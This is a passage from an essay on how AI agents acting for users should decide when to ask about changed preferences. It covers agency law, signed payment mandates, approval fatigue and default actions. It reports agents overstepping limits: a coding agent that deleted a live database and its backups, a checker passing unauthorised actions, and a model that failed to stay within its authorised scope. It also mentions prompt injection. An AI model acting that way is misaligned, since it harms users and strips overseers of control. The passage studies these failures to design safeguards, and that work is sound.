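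Sun and colleagues found that the sensor should never take a new reading while an earlier one is in transit, because the new one would become outdated while waiting in the queue. Likewise, a learner waiting for an answer should hold its next question and revise it when the user replies. The comparison is imperfect because a reading describes the moment the sensor took it, while a late answer describes what the user wants when she writes it.

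### When preferences jump

Preferences sometimes change by a lot, several at a time. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, participants named a new experience they had planned and six preferences it might affect, then rated those preferences before and after. In 17.5% of the 470 cases with complete ratings, between two and five of the six preferences moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. At that rate, someone who has one such experience every two weeks would have a cluster of changes about every 80 days. Clusters are probably less frequent for preferences in general, because participants picked preferences they expected to change and some of the movement may be noise.

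The square-root rule still gives a sensible schedule when preferences jump. Suppose a preference jumps about once in 100 days, and acting on the old one costs 4 dollars a day. The chance that the learner's estimate is out of date grows by about one percentage point a day, so the expected loss grows by 4 cents a day. That makes $g$ 0.04 again, so the learner should ask every 10 days.

The average loss is the same, but losses are much less even. About nine in ten questions will reveal nothing, and the rest will reveal a mistake that has cost 4 dollars a day for an average of five days. If the user mentions a new job, the learner can ask straight away and avoid most of that loss. It should ask what she now wants, because the models in *HorizonBench* were poor at inferring this from the event.

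Neither calculation covers a loss that comes all at once. Selling the car costs the user 8,000 dollars within hours of the jump, and asking the user five days later can't recover any of it.

### Several preferences and one user

A learner that manages someone's household has many preferences to keep up to date, and some matter more than others. If drift in one preference does a hundred times as much harm as drift in another, the rule assigns ten times as many questions to the first. The same proportions are best if the user sets a fixed limit. If she allows eleven questions a month for these two preferences, the learner should ask ten about the first and one about the second.

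Some preferences matter only rarely. If the user sells a car once in ten years, her price for it can change without harm until a buyer appears. The learner should ask about the price then, provided she can answer, and leave it out of scheduled check-ins.

Grouping questions saves more than fine-tuning when to ask each one. Suppose that, of the 2 dollars a check-in costs, 1.50 is for interrupting the user and 0.50 is for answering. Five preferences like the grocery budget, each on its own ten-day timetable, cost 2 dollars a day in total and interrupt her every other day. If the learner asks about all five together, each check-in costs $1.50 + 5 \times 0.50 = 4$ dollars and the combined $g$ is 0.20. The best interval is then $\sqrt{8/0.20}$, or 6.3 days, and the total cost falls to 1.26 dollars a day. The user gets fewer than a third as many interruptions, and the learner asks about each preference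 more often.

The learner can ask about a less important preference during some of these check-ins. If the preference's $g$ is 0.0025, it rarely justifies a separate interruption, but adding it to a conversation already under way costs only 0.50. The rule then gives an interval of 20 days, so the learner should include it in every third check-in.

The changes that Li and colleagues recorded came in clusters, which is another reason to group questions. If the user says that she now works from home, the learner should also ask about lunches and heating, even if those questions aren't due yet. If all her answers are the same as last time, it can stop early. The people whom Dey and colleagues surveyed rarely wanted an assistant to check a preference that still held, so a long list of confirmations will probably annoy her.

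### Users who stop thinking about the answer

The rule assumes that asking more often always gives the learner fresher information. A user who gets the same question every morning may start tapping "fine" without reading it. If she thinks about a question with probability $r$, and otherwise gives an answer that tells the learner nothing, the average cost becomes

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{gT}{2}\cdot\frac{2-r}{r}$$

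With a fixed $r$ below 1, this formula gives a shorter interval between questions to make up for the wasted ones. That is a mistake if frequent questions made her careless. Take the fast drift from earlier, where $g$ is 4 and the simple rule sets a daily question. Suppose she gives thought to 20% of the questions when they come daily, but 90% when they come every three days. Asking daily then costs 20 dollars a day, while asking every three days costs 8.

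Careless answers also distort the learner's estimate of $g$. A user who always taps "fine" appears to have perfectly stable preferences, so the learner asks less and less often while its figures go out of date. To make this less likely, the designer can have the learner sometimes ask her to choose between two different grocery orders, a question she can't answer with "fine".

### Ask before an absence

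When the learner expects the user to be away, it should consider asking early. Suppose she last answered $d$ days ago and is about to leave for $A$ days, and the learner will ask again on her return in any case. A question before she leaves makes its information $d$ days fresher on every day of the absence, which saves $g\,d\,A$. The question is worth asking if

$$d \times A > \frac{c}{g}$$

In the grocery example, $c/g$ is 50. If the user last answered eight days ago and is leaving for two weeks, $d \times A$ is 112, so the learner should ask. If she is leaving for a weekend, $d \times A$ is 16, so the question can wait.

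A night's sleep is only a third of a day, so a learner following the formula would almost never ask a question at bedtime. A bedtime question wouldn't have helped the owner of the car. If the learner had asked her price for the car at eleven o'clock, she would have said 20,000 dollars, and that answer would have been correct until the dollar crashed.

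## Divide the duty to ask between the user and the learner

If the car's owner had woken up in time, she could have stopped the sale by telling the learner about the crash. Dai had asked Shah whether that was the owner's job or the learner's. A designer could make the user responsible for announcing changes, make the learner responsible for noticing them, or divide the duty according to what each can see.

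### If the user must announce every change

The case for putting the duty on the user is that she knows what she wants better than any model can predict it. She never gets an unwanted question, and she decides when her opinion matters, rather than leaving that to the learner. She can also predict what the learner will do, because it follows her last instructions until she changes them.

With the devalued dollar, though, she has to hear about the crash in time, remember that the learner stored her price for the car in dollars, and work out that it will treat the new bids as a good deal and sell. If she has a 50% chance of completing each step, she prevents the sale one time in eight. If she is asleep, she can't prevent it. She could protect everything she owns with one message, "don't sell anything for dollars", but she would think to send it only if she had already worked out the problem.

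She also has to be able to see what the learner is doing and stop it. In five of the 30 products that *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers, users can't easily intervene once the AI agent has started a task. Twelve either give users no way to monitor usage or notify them only when they reach a usage limit. Even when users can intervene, they sometimes don't have time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

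### If the learner must notice and ask

Making the learner responsible works much better for the car. The learner has access to its own plans and can follow hundreds of prices through the night. Its designers can also test whether it asks at the right moments, which they can't do with users.

Suppose the learner sends 30 dollars a month to a charity, and the user loses faith in that charity. No price changes and she overrides nothing, so the learner has no evidence that she has changed her mind. To be sure of catching the change, it would have to ask before every payment. If she changes her mind once in ten years, the learner would ask 120 questions to find out something she could have told it in one sentence.

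The learner may also have to compete with other agents for the user's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes a manager with two AI agents. One is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building an online checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Neither agent can decide well whether to wait for an answer by looking only at its own task, because the decision also depends on how busy the manager is and what the other agent needs. Agents can find some missing details in the records of earlier orders, and they should look there before interrupting anyone.

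### If each reports what it can see

Splitting the duty means that each side reports what it is likely to learn first.

| What changed | Who is likely to know first | What the user should do | What the learner should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dollar crashes overnight | The learner | Give a new price when asked | Hold the sale, explain the crash and ask |
| She loses faith in a charity | The user | Say so | Stop the payments |
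| She takes a job in another town | The user | Mention the job | Ask which arrangements it affects |
| The learner finds a new way to do a task | The learner | Accept or refuse | Describe the plan and its likely effects |

The user has less to do here than under the first rule, because she reports the change and the learner works out the consequences. The learner no longer has to detect thoughts she has kept to herself. Economists who study accident law similarly argue that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should be responsible for preventing it.

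Dividing the duty works least well for changes that both the user and the learner can see. Suppose the user would notice and report 60% of such changes, and the learner would notice and ask about 70%. If they work independently, together they miss 12%. But if each relies on the other, and their rates drop to 30% and 40%, they miss 42%, which is more than the 30% the learner would have missed working alone. A designer should therefore make one of them responsible for these changes, and the learner is the better choice because it can check prices with almost no effort. The user can still report changes if the product makes it easy. Microsoft advises developers to time interruptions to the user's current task and to let her give feedback about her preferences during ordinary use.

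### Who interrupts and who asks in practice

Most of the evidence about real users comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In this study, a "turn" begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced people interrupted it in around 9%. Yet experienced people also let it run without any manual approval more often, in over 40% of sessions by their 750th session, compared with about 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions. Anthropic thinks that people move from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, but acknowledges that experienced users may attempt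 harder tasks. The pattern could also arise because people who dislike working this way stop using the product long before their 750th session.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. For a learner with an outdated preference model, the reasons for these stops matter more than their frequency. Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%) or to clarify a vague request (13%). Checking whether an earlier preference still held wasn't among the five most common reasons. Of the user interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and only 5% changed the requirements partway through.

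*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset, gives a less favorable picture of how often the agent asks. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, about fifteen times the rate at which the agent asked for clarification.

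That ratio doesn't prove the agent should have asked fifteen times as many questions, because programmers can usually undo a bad change, so acting first is often reasonable. Most of the objections weren't changes of mind, either. Baumann and colleagues classed the user as redirecting the goal in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8% of other sessions.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether agents or users step in more often, and together they don't settle the question. They cover different people and tasks, and both relied on language models to classify much of the behaviour. Neither can show how often an agent should have asked but nobody noticed. A session is also too short to show how a preference changes over months. Programmers can test an agent's work before releasing it, which the owner of a car can't do with a sale.

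### Does frequent approval amount to oversight?

Many products handle the duty to ask by requesting permission for each action. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

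A high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. A tester has to know which requests users should refuse to find out whether they are paying attention.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

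The value of an approval depends on how much more readily the reviewer approves good requests than bad ones:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{bad}\mid\text{approved})}{\Pr(\text{good}\mid\text{approved})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{bad})}{\Pr(\text{good})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{approved}\mid\text{bad})}{\Pr(\text{approved}\mid\text{good})}$$

Suppose again that 1% of requests are dangerous. A reviewer who approves 86.4% of those, as the testers did, and 97.1% of the safe ones will approve 97% overall. An approved request then has a 0.89% chance of being dangerous, barely lower than the 1% before her review. If she catches only 5% of dangerous requests, the chance is 0.98%.

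The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing most permission requests in its product with auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

That system blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who clicks through routine requests adds very little to a check this good. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves.

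Automatic checks have trouble with consent, however. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the checker let 17% through. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the checker had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, the car's owner once said she would accept 20,000 dollars, and a checker could easily take that as her consent.

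People seem to engage more with larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the difference may arise because plans give users more to object to, so it doesn't prove that people review plans well. But a plan at least shows the user what the agent intends to do, which she needs to know to predict a sale. Asking less often should help too. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would send one request for every 125 actions.

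If people approve an agent's actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and inserting harmless but wrong proposals to see whether they notice. Similarly, a designer could have a household learner occasionally propose a sale at an absurd price, and block the sale if the user agrees. The user should know in advance that such tests happen.

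### What the law expects of human agents

People have long entrusted their affairs to others who might face a change in prices before they could write home for instructions. The law calls the person who gives the task the principal and the one who acts for her the agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) summarizes the American rules, and courts often consult it, though it doesn't bind them.

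Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to. His belief has to fit what she has communicated to him. An instruction from last month therefore isn't enough if he can no longer reasonably think she wants it carried out. Under section 3.09, his authority also ends when circumstances arise from which he "should reasonably conclude" that she would no longer assent. *Implied Termination* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) gives the example of an agent whose principal has told him to buy silver. If the price doubles overnight, he may have to infer that his authority has ended or is on hold.

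This standard is stricter than the value of information, which depends on the learner's own beliefs. A human agent's certainty wouldn't excuse him for failing to ask if a reasonable person in his place would have had doubts. For example, an agent told to sell a car for $20,000 who then received bids of $120,000 would be expected to find out why.

The principal also has duties. Under section 3.10, if she withdraws the agent's authority, the withdrawal takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. A user who has lost faith in a charity therefore has to tell the learner, while the learner has to notice the crash, which is close to the split in the table above.

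Section 8.06 is a good model for how an agent should ask for instructions, although it covers only requests for consent to something that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, such as acting for the other side in a deal. The agent must disclose every material fact that he knows or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. A phone call about the bid that left out the crash would not meet that standard.

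Courts haven't always given agents this much discretion. In 1825, in *Courcier v. Ritter*, the Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania considered a Philadelphia merchant who had shipped coffee to Bordeaux with orders to sell it "immediately on arrival". The court held that his agent there had to sell as soon as he could, whatever the loss, and could not use his own discretion. The two rules can be reconciled because the merchant had given a clear order about timing, and so had accepted whatever price the market offered that day, whereas the car's owner named a price and said nothing about what a dollar would buy. If she wants the car sold by Friday at any price, she can say so.

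### When nobody can reach the principal

The law also lets an agent go beyond his normal authority in an emergency. According to a Lumen Learning textbook, if something unforeseen happens and it is impracticable to contact the principal, the agent may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss to her. *Authority and Necessity in the Law of Agency* describes a similar doctrine in English law, agency of necessity, which applies only if there is an emergency and it is impracticable to communicate with the principal.

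Some American states go further and let an agent disobey instructions. The California Civil Code's *Power to disobey instructions* (1872) allows this when disobeying is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate with her. The Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) has almost the same wording.

A burst pipe in an empty house fits these rules well. The learner can't reach the owner, the damage grows by the minute, and nearly anyone would want it to call a plumber. The car sale fits them badly, because the user still has her car if the learner turns down the bid, so she doesn't face a substantial loss. The learner can also phone her, even though she is asleep. Waking her would be a burden, but a smaller one than losing the equivalent of 8,000 dollars.

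The California rule would be risky if a learner applied it using its own preference model. By the learner's figures, she gains 100,000 dollars by selling, which looks "clearly" in her interest. The learner could use the same reasoning to override an instruction to keep the car. The exception is safe only if the learner judges her interest by evidence that the crash hasn't distorted, such as what the money will buy.

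### Where the comparison breaks down

The Restatement defines an agent as a person who consents to act for another, so software doesn't qualify. Agency law may still be a sensible guide for designers, but they can't assume a court would apply it to a learner as it would to a human agent.

Its standards also rely on human common sense. "Should reasonably conclude" has a definite meaning for people because they share knowledge about how others react when prices rise tenfold. Chao and colleagues' tests showed that language models often miss indirect consequences of a new fact, so a designer who only told a learner to act like a reasonable agent would be relying on it for the step it does worst. It would be safer to specify some circumstances that suspend the learner's authority, such as a large move in exchange rates.

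A learner also differs from a human agent in scale. A careless human agent may sell one person's car by mistake, but if a company gives the same learner to a million households, all the copies may make the same mistake at once. A human agent also has reason to be careful because his principal can sue him. Software has no money to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit has to give the company that builds or runs it a reason to be careful.

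### Who bears the loss

Deciding who had a duty to speak does not settle who bears the loss. Suppose the learner continues the charity payments for three months after the user privately changes her mind. The learner breaks no duty, because it has no notice of the change, and the user bears the loss of 90 dollars.

A sale can also bind her even though the learner had no authority to make it. Under section 3.11, third parties may be able to rely on an agent's apparent authority after his actual authority has ended, as long as they reasonably believe he still has it. Suppose the learner has sold things through the user's account for years, and a buyer has no reason to think this sale is different. If the law treated the learner as an agent, the buyer might be able to keep the car. But somebody bidding ten times yesterday's price presumably knows about the crash, and a court might ask whether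 he also had reason to suspect that the owner's instructions were out of date.

An agent can also breach his duty without having to pay compensation. Story, in *Defences Of Agents Against Their Principals*, lists cases in which an agent isn't liable to his principal for departing from his instructions. These include cases where his failure didn't cause the loss and cases where the instructions misled him. If the learner sells the car without asking the user, but gets 250,000 dollars when her price after the crash would have been 200,000, she has probably lost nothing and has no claim.

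The learner's designers should still count that sale as a failure. Suppose a learner wrongly skips a question twenty times, and only one of the resulting sales costs anyone money. A company that tracks only complaints and claims will find just one of the twenty errors, and the learner will keep selling things without asking.

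## Set limits before the user leaves

At bedtime, the car's owner could have told the learner what her price depended on, though not what she would want after a crash that hadn't happened yet. A user gives a learner standing authority when she lets it act while she is away, within limits she has set in advance. It is difficult to write limits that still protect her after prices move.

### A permission for one night

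Suppose the user signs the permission below at 11 p.m. Her list of things for sale includes the car because she would sell it to a keen enough buyer. The last column shows how each clause affects the $120,000 bid that arrives at 4 a.m.

| Clause | What the user signs | Effect on the bid |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted acts | "Sell things on my list, including the car, and pay for urgent repairs. Leave everything else until I'm awake." | Allows the sale |
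| Spending cap | "Spend at most 500 dollars tonight, counting fees and anything you spend under my other permissions." | None, because a sale brings money in |
| Price range | "Sell the car for 20,000 to 30,000 dollars, and only if that is at least five-thirds of today's price for similar cars." | Blocks the sale |
| Expiry | "This permission ends at eight in the morning. Withdraw any open offers by then." | Allows the sale |
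| Suspending events | "Stop all sales if the dollar has moved more than 5% against other major currencies since I last confirmed my price, or if you can't get exchange rates." | Blocks the sale |
| Deputy | "My brother in Singapore can pause this permission or approve a repair above the cap. He can't approve selling the car." | Can't unblock the sale |
| Record | "Write down every offer, what you did about it, and the prices you relied on." | She reads about the bid at breakfast |

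The suspension stops the sale because the dollar has lost nine-tenths of its value. If the learner received the exchange rates late, the price range would still stop the sale, because the bid is above 30,000 but below the 200,000 that the comparison with similar cars now requires.

An upper limit on a sale price is useful, even though few people would refuse extra money, because it can detect a crash in the dollar without outside data. It misses smaller crashes, though. If the dollar loses half its value, bids for the car reach 24,000, which is inside the range but buys only what 12,000 did before. The comparison with similar cars catches this case, because the required price is then 40,000.

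The suspension depends on how far the exchange rate has moved since the day she last confirmed her price, so it also responds to a gradual fall. If the dollar fell 4% every night, a trigger based only on the past day would never trip, and bids would pass 20,000 on the thirteenth night. But with the earlier starting date, ordinary currency movements will sometimes stop sales needlessly. Suppose a crash comes on one night in 10,000 and costs her 8,000 dollars, and only the trigger would prevent that loss. The trigger then saves her an average of 80 cents a night. If each needless stop costs her 20 dollars, the trigger is worth having as long as it trips needlessly on fewer than one night in 25.

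A time limit on each permission protects her against changes that nobody listed. If her preferences jump roughly once every 100 days, the chance of a jump is 0.4% during a nine-hour permission and 13% during a two-week one. The learner shouldn't renew a permission just because she hasn't objected, since she may not have seen anything to object to. It also has to withdraw its open offers before the permission ends, or a buyer could accept one afterward.

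Engineers are starting to standardise such permissions. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes technical standards for the internet. Its September 2026 draft, *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, requires a permission to state what the agent may do, what constrains it, and how long the permission is valid. The constraints could include an event that suspends the permission, but the person writing the permission has to think of it.

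### Limits that keep their meaning

A crash affects limits in different ways. Here is what a tenfold rise in prices does to four of them.

| Limit | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the car for at least 20,000 dollars | Protects her price | Protects a tenth of her price |
| Spend at most 500 dollars on repairs | Covers a 300-dollar plumber | Falls far short of a 3,000-dollar plumber |
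| Sell the car for at least five-thirds of the price of similar cars | Requires 20,000 dollars | Requires 200,000 dollars |
| Sell at most one thing a night | One thing | One thing |

If the limits are set in dollars, a minimum price becomes too weak and a spending cap becomes too tight to work. A cap on losses would be useless because the learner's outdated model shows a gain of 100,000 dollars on the car.

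Limits on quantities and relative prices are more reliable, but relative prices can also mislead. If a glut halved the price of used cars and nothing else changed, five-thirds of the new price would be only 10,000 dollars. The sample permission therefore also keeps the 20,000-dollar minimum, and the learner must meet both conditions.

The user could also tie the spending cap to prices, so that it rose to 5,000 dollars after the crash and covered the plumber, but then faulty or faked price data would let the learner spend more. A sensible rule lets the learner tighten a limit by itself but allows only a person to loosen one. In the sample, the learner can stop selling as soon as exchange rates look wrong, but it has to ask the user's brother before it spends 3,000 dollars on a repair. He might hesitate, because if her savings are still 50,000 dollars, the plumber now costs 6% of them instead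 of 0.6%.

A spending cap can also fail if changing it resets the count of what the agent has spent. The company Dakota describes this problem in the documentation for its payment product. Customers used to change an agent's limit by cancelling its permission and creating a new one. Because the system counted spending separately for each permission, the agent got a full new budget each time. Now, if a customer raises an agent's monthly limit from 10,000 to 20,000 dollars after it has spent 9,000, the agent has 11,000 left. Under the old method it would have had 20,000. The sample avoids the problem by counting what the learner spends under all her permissions.

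### How signed mandates work

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a working design for purchases made while the user is away. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which added support for these purchases, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a FIDO working group will review and further develop the protocol, so the details may change.

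The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls a signed permission a mandate. The user approves an "open" mandate, which sets limits, and the agent later signs a "closed" one for a particular purchase. A purchase goes like this:

1. The shopping agent turns the user's request into a set of limits and repeats back what it thinks she wants.
2. A separate program with no language model in it shows her the limits. She confirms who she is, for example with a fingerprint, and the program signs two open mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
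3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the contents and price.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that basket, and sends each one along with the open mandate it relies on.
5. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment limits and releases a payment token. The merchant checks the limits on the goods.
6. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts that record whether they accepted the mandates.

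The signing program may use the user's own key or one belonging to the company that provides the agent. If it uses the company's key, the user depends on the company to keep that key away from the agent.

In one worked example, the user authorises a pair of gold trainers in women's size 9, from one shop, for up to 200 dollars. The agent buys them for 199. To try a different basket under the same mandate, it would have to wait for a receipt rejecting the first, so that it can't buy two pairs with one permission. The mandates and receipts serve as the record for her return, and as evidence if she disputes the purchase.

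### What the limits cover

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists eight kinds of limit on payments. The user can set a range for each payment, a total budget, how often and how many times the agent may pay, and the dates on which it may pay. She can also restrict who gets the money, which card or account it comes from, and which service starts the payment. The eighth kind ties the payment to its checkout mandate. She can also list acceptable items and merchants for the purchase itself.

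The range limits only individual payments. With a maximum of 200 dollars and permission for twelve payments, the agent could spend 2,400 dollars unless she also set a budget. As in Dakota's old system, the budget counts spending under one mandate, so a second mandate for the same job would have its own budget. The text is also inconsistent, because it defines the range in whole cents but gives a maximum of 100.50 in one example. Two developers could therefore interpret the same limit as amounts that differ by a factor of 100.

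Some wishes don't fit any of these limits. One of Google's examples in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than 1,000 dollars. The price is easy to set as a limit, but the agent can express "close to the main stage" only by listing particular tickets, which may not be on sale yet.

None of the listed limits adjusts to price changes or suspends the mandate in response to an event. For purchases, this usually errs on the safe side. If all prices rise tenfold, the trainers cost 1,990 dollars but the mandate still allows only 200, so the agent buys nothing.

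The protocol covers only purchases, but suppose a developer copied its price range into a mandate for selling things. With only a minimum of 20,000 dollars, the car could sell for 120,000. But the format makes the minimum optional and the maximum compulsory, so the user would have to name a highest price. A maximum of 30,000 would block that sale, while it would go through if she entered a million because she couldn't see the point of a maximum.

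Developers can add new kinds of limit by giving each one a name, a list of its fields and a method for checking it. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a merchant or payment company that doesn't recognise a limit has to treat it as failed. If the user's mandate included "suspend if the dollar has fallen 5%", a shop that didn't recognise this limit would refuse the purchase instead of possibly ignoring it and selling her the goods. Refusing is the right response for a safety limit, but a new limit will block many purchases until most shops support it.

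### When the user comes back, and when the mandate ends

A merchant can require the user to return and confirm a purchase if it isn't sure it can supply what she wants, for instance because she hasn't named a specific product. If a merchant or payment company can't tell whether a purchase meets a limit, it can return an error, and the agent may then bring her back to approve the purchase directly. If the purchase clearly breaks a limit, it returns a different error, which ends the attempt. None of the listed limits would bring her back if the dollar crashed.

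AP2 recommends that developers set an open mandate to expire after the shortest time in which the agent can do its job, but the expiry field is optional. The trainers mandate lasts one hour. AP2 has no separate rule for what happens when time runs out. Presumably an expired mandate fails verification, which ends the attempt, and the agent has to get a new one from the user. The AP2 documentation recommends that the agent's provider give the user a way to manage active mandates, and it calls notifications important even when the agent is acting alone. But no rule requires the agent to report that a mandate expired before the job was done, so a user who expected concert tickets might find out only when she looked for them.

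### What developers tell agents to do while they wait

AI companies also publish general rules for agents that would have to wait for an answer they need. Both companies discussed here revise their documents, so later versions may differ.

Anthropic acknowledges in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that stopping for human input can take a lot of time on long tasks. It wants Claude to find a way to ask a person its question, make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working productively in the meantime. Claude should take special care over destructive actions, because a pause is usually most worth the delay just before one. Anthropic also expects Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. If Claude can't see how to do a task as specified, it should report that and leave any safeguards in place.

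The late-2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec call for something closer to the sample permission. An agent working on its own needs an agreed scope covering the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must pause. Every scope needs a timer or similar limit, after which the agent stops unless someone with the authority renews the scope. An agent that can't finish within its scope should stop and ask for a new one. OpenAI also wants agents to work productively while they wait for a reply and to prefer steps they can undo, such as editing a file after saving a copy. Before permanently deleting records, an agent should summarise what will be lost and ask for confirmation.

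The two sets of rules agree on reversible work, destructive steps and staying in scope. OpenAI is more explicit about outdated permissions. If an agent learns that its scope may rest on a faulty premise, or may no longer reflect what people want, it should generally pause and check. A learner that followed this rule would pause the car sale as soon as it noticed the crash.

Claude would have to reach this conclusion by judgement. It would first have to recognise that selling a car is hard to undo, even though a sale destroys nothing. Anthropic also tells Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own that the people it works for would forbid if asked. This instruction helps only if Claude can predict their answer correctly, and the learner's outdated model predicts that the user would be delighted with 120,000 dollars.

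### Who checks that the agent keeps to its limits

Written limits help only if the agent keeps to them. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

AP2 is designed with agents like this in mind. It treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The merchant and the payment company check the limits with ordinary code and refuse any purchase that breaks them, whatever the agent intended. An agent can still make a poor choice within the limits, such as overpriced trainers at 199 dollars, but the user knows the most she can lose.

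These checks protect her only if someone carries them out. A learner with her password for an auction site can sell the car there without showing anyone a mandate. To make the sample permission binding, the learner's designer would have to withhold the password and give the learner an account on which the site checks every sale against the clauses she signed.

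## Choose what to do when nobody answers

The limits a user sets before she leaves usually allow several actions, including doing nothing. The learner therefore needs a default action to take when it has a question and can't get an answer in time. Here is how it would handle the bid for the car, a burst pipe in the kitchen and a weekly grocery order under each of seven possible defaults, if her permission covered all three.

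| Default action | Bid of 120,000 dollars for the car | Burst pipe | Grocery order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for an answer | The bid expires | Water runs until she replies | The order misses its delivery slot |
| Do nothing | The bid expires | Water runs until she comes home | No food arrives |
| Carry on as before | Sells, because the bid is above 20,000 | Does nothing, because the old plan has no step for leaks | Places the usual order |
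| Keep the house as she left it | Keeps the car | Calls a plumber | Replaces only what has run out |
| Preserve option value | Sells, if it counts what 120,000 dollars used to buy | Shuts off the water | Buys food that keeps |
| Take a small reversible step and report it | Asks the bidder to wait until nine | Shuts off the water | Places an order she can cancel |
| Act on predicted approval | Sells | Calls a plumber | Places the usual order |

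An AI that waits or does nothing won't sell the car, but it will let the kitchen flood. If it carries on as before or acts on predicted approval, it will keep the fridge full but sell the car. Taking a small reversible step works well in all three cases, but only because such a step happens to be available in each.

### Wait, or carry on as before

A learner can wait for an answer before acting, which is safe when nothing expires or gets worse in the meantime. But if nobody is there to answer, every task that depends on the answer stalls indefinitely, so the software has to detect whether a user is present. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues the design decisions in a harness, the program that carries out a language model's actions. One of its rules counts a stretch of work as watched only if it is marked as started by the user. Joshi lists this rule as believed, not tested.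 Even a correct mark doesn't show that the user is still available, since someone who starts a job at 11 p.m. may be asleep when a question comes at 4 a.m.

Waiting works better with a deadline. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a "defer" control that holds an action until a condition is met. If the deadline passes first, the system decides again, often by pausing or passing the matter to someone else. The deadline has to leave time for that next step. If a bid expires at six and the user's brother needs half an hour to reply, the learner should stop waiting for the user at half past five and ask him.

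Carrying on as before means continuing whatever the user last approved. Shah recommended this for slow drift, and it is the right default when stopping would itself do damage, as with the heating in January. It also suits a task that is unsafe to leave half done. If the learner has withdrawn the user's savings from one account and hasn't yet paid them into another, it should finish the transfer before it stops.

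The learner risks continuing an arrangement after the reason for it has gone. She approved "Sell above 20,000 dollars", for example, and a learner that keeps following that instruction will sell the car. The learner should therefore continue only those arrangements whose underlying facts still hold, which it can check if it stored the facts with the instruction. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) calls the property a designer wants here "anchor-absence resilience", meaning that the system can continue safely, cut back automatically or wait in a controlled state while the responsible person is temporarily away. A high level of automation doesn't provide this by itself.

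### What counts as doing nothing

Researchers who study side effects have had to define "doing nothing" precisely. They want an agent to do its task without breaking things nobody mentioned, so they subtract a penalty from its reward for changing the world. To measure the change, they need a baseline state of the world to compare with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares.

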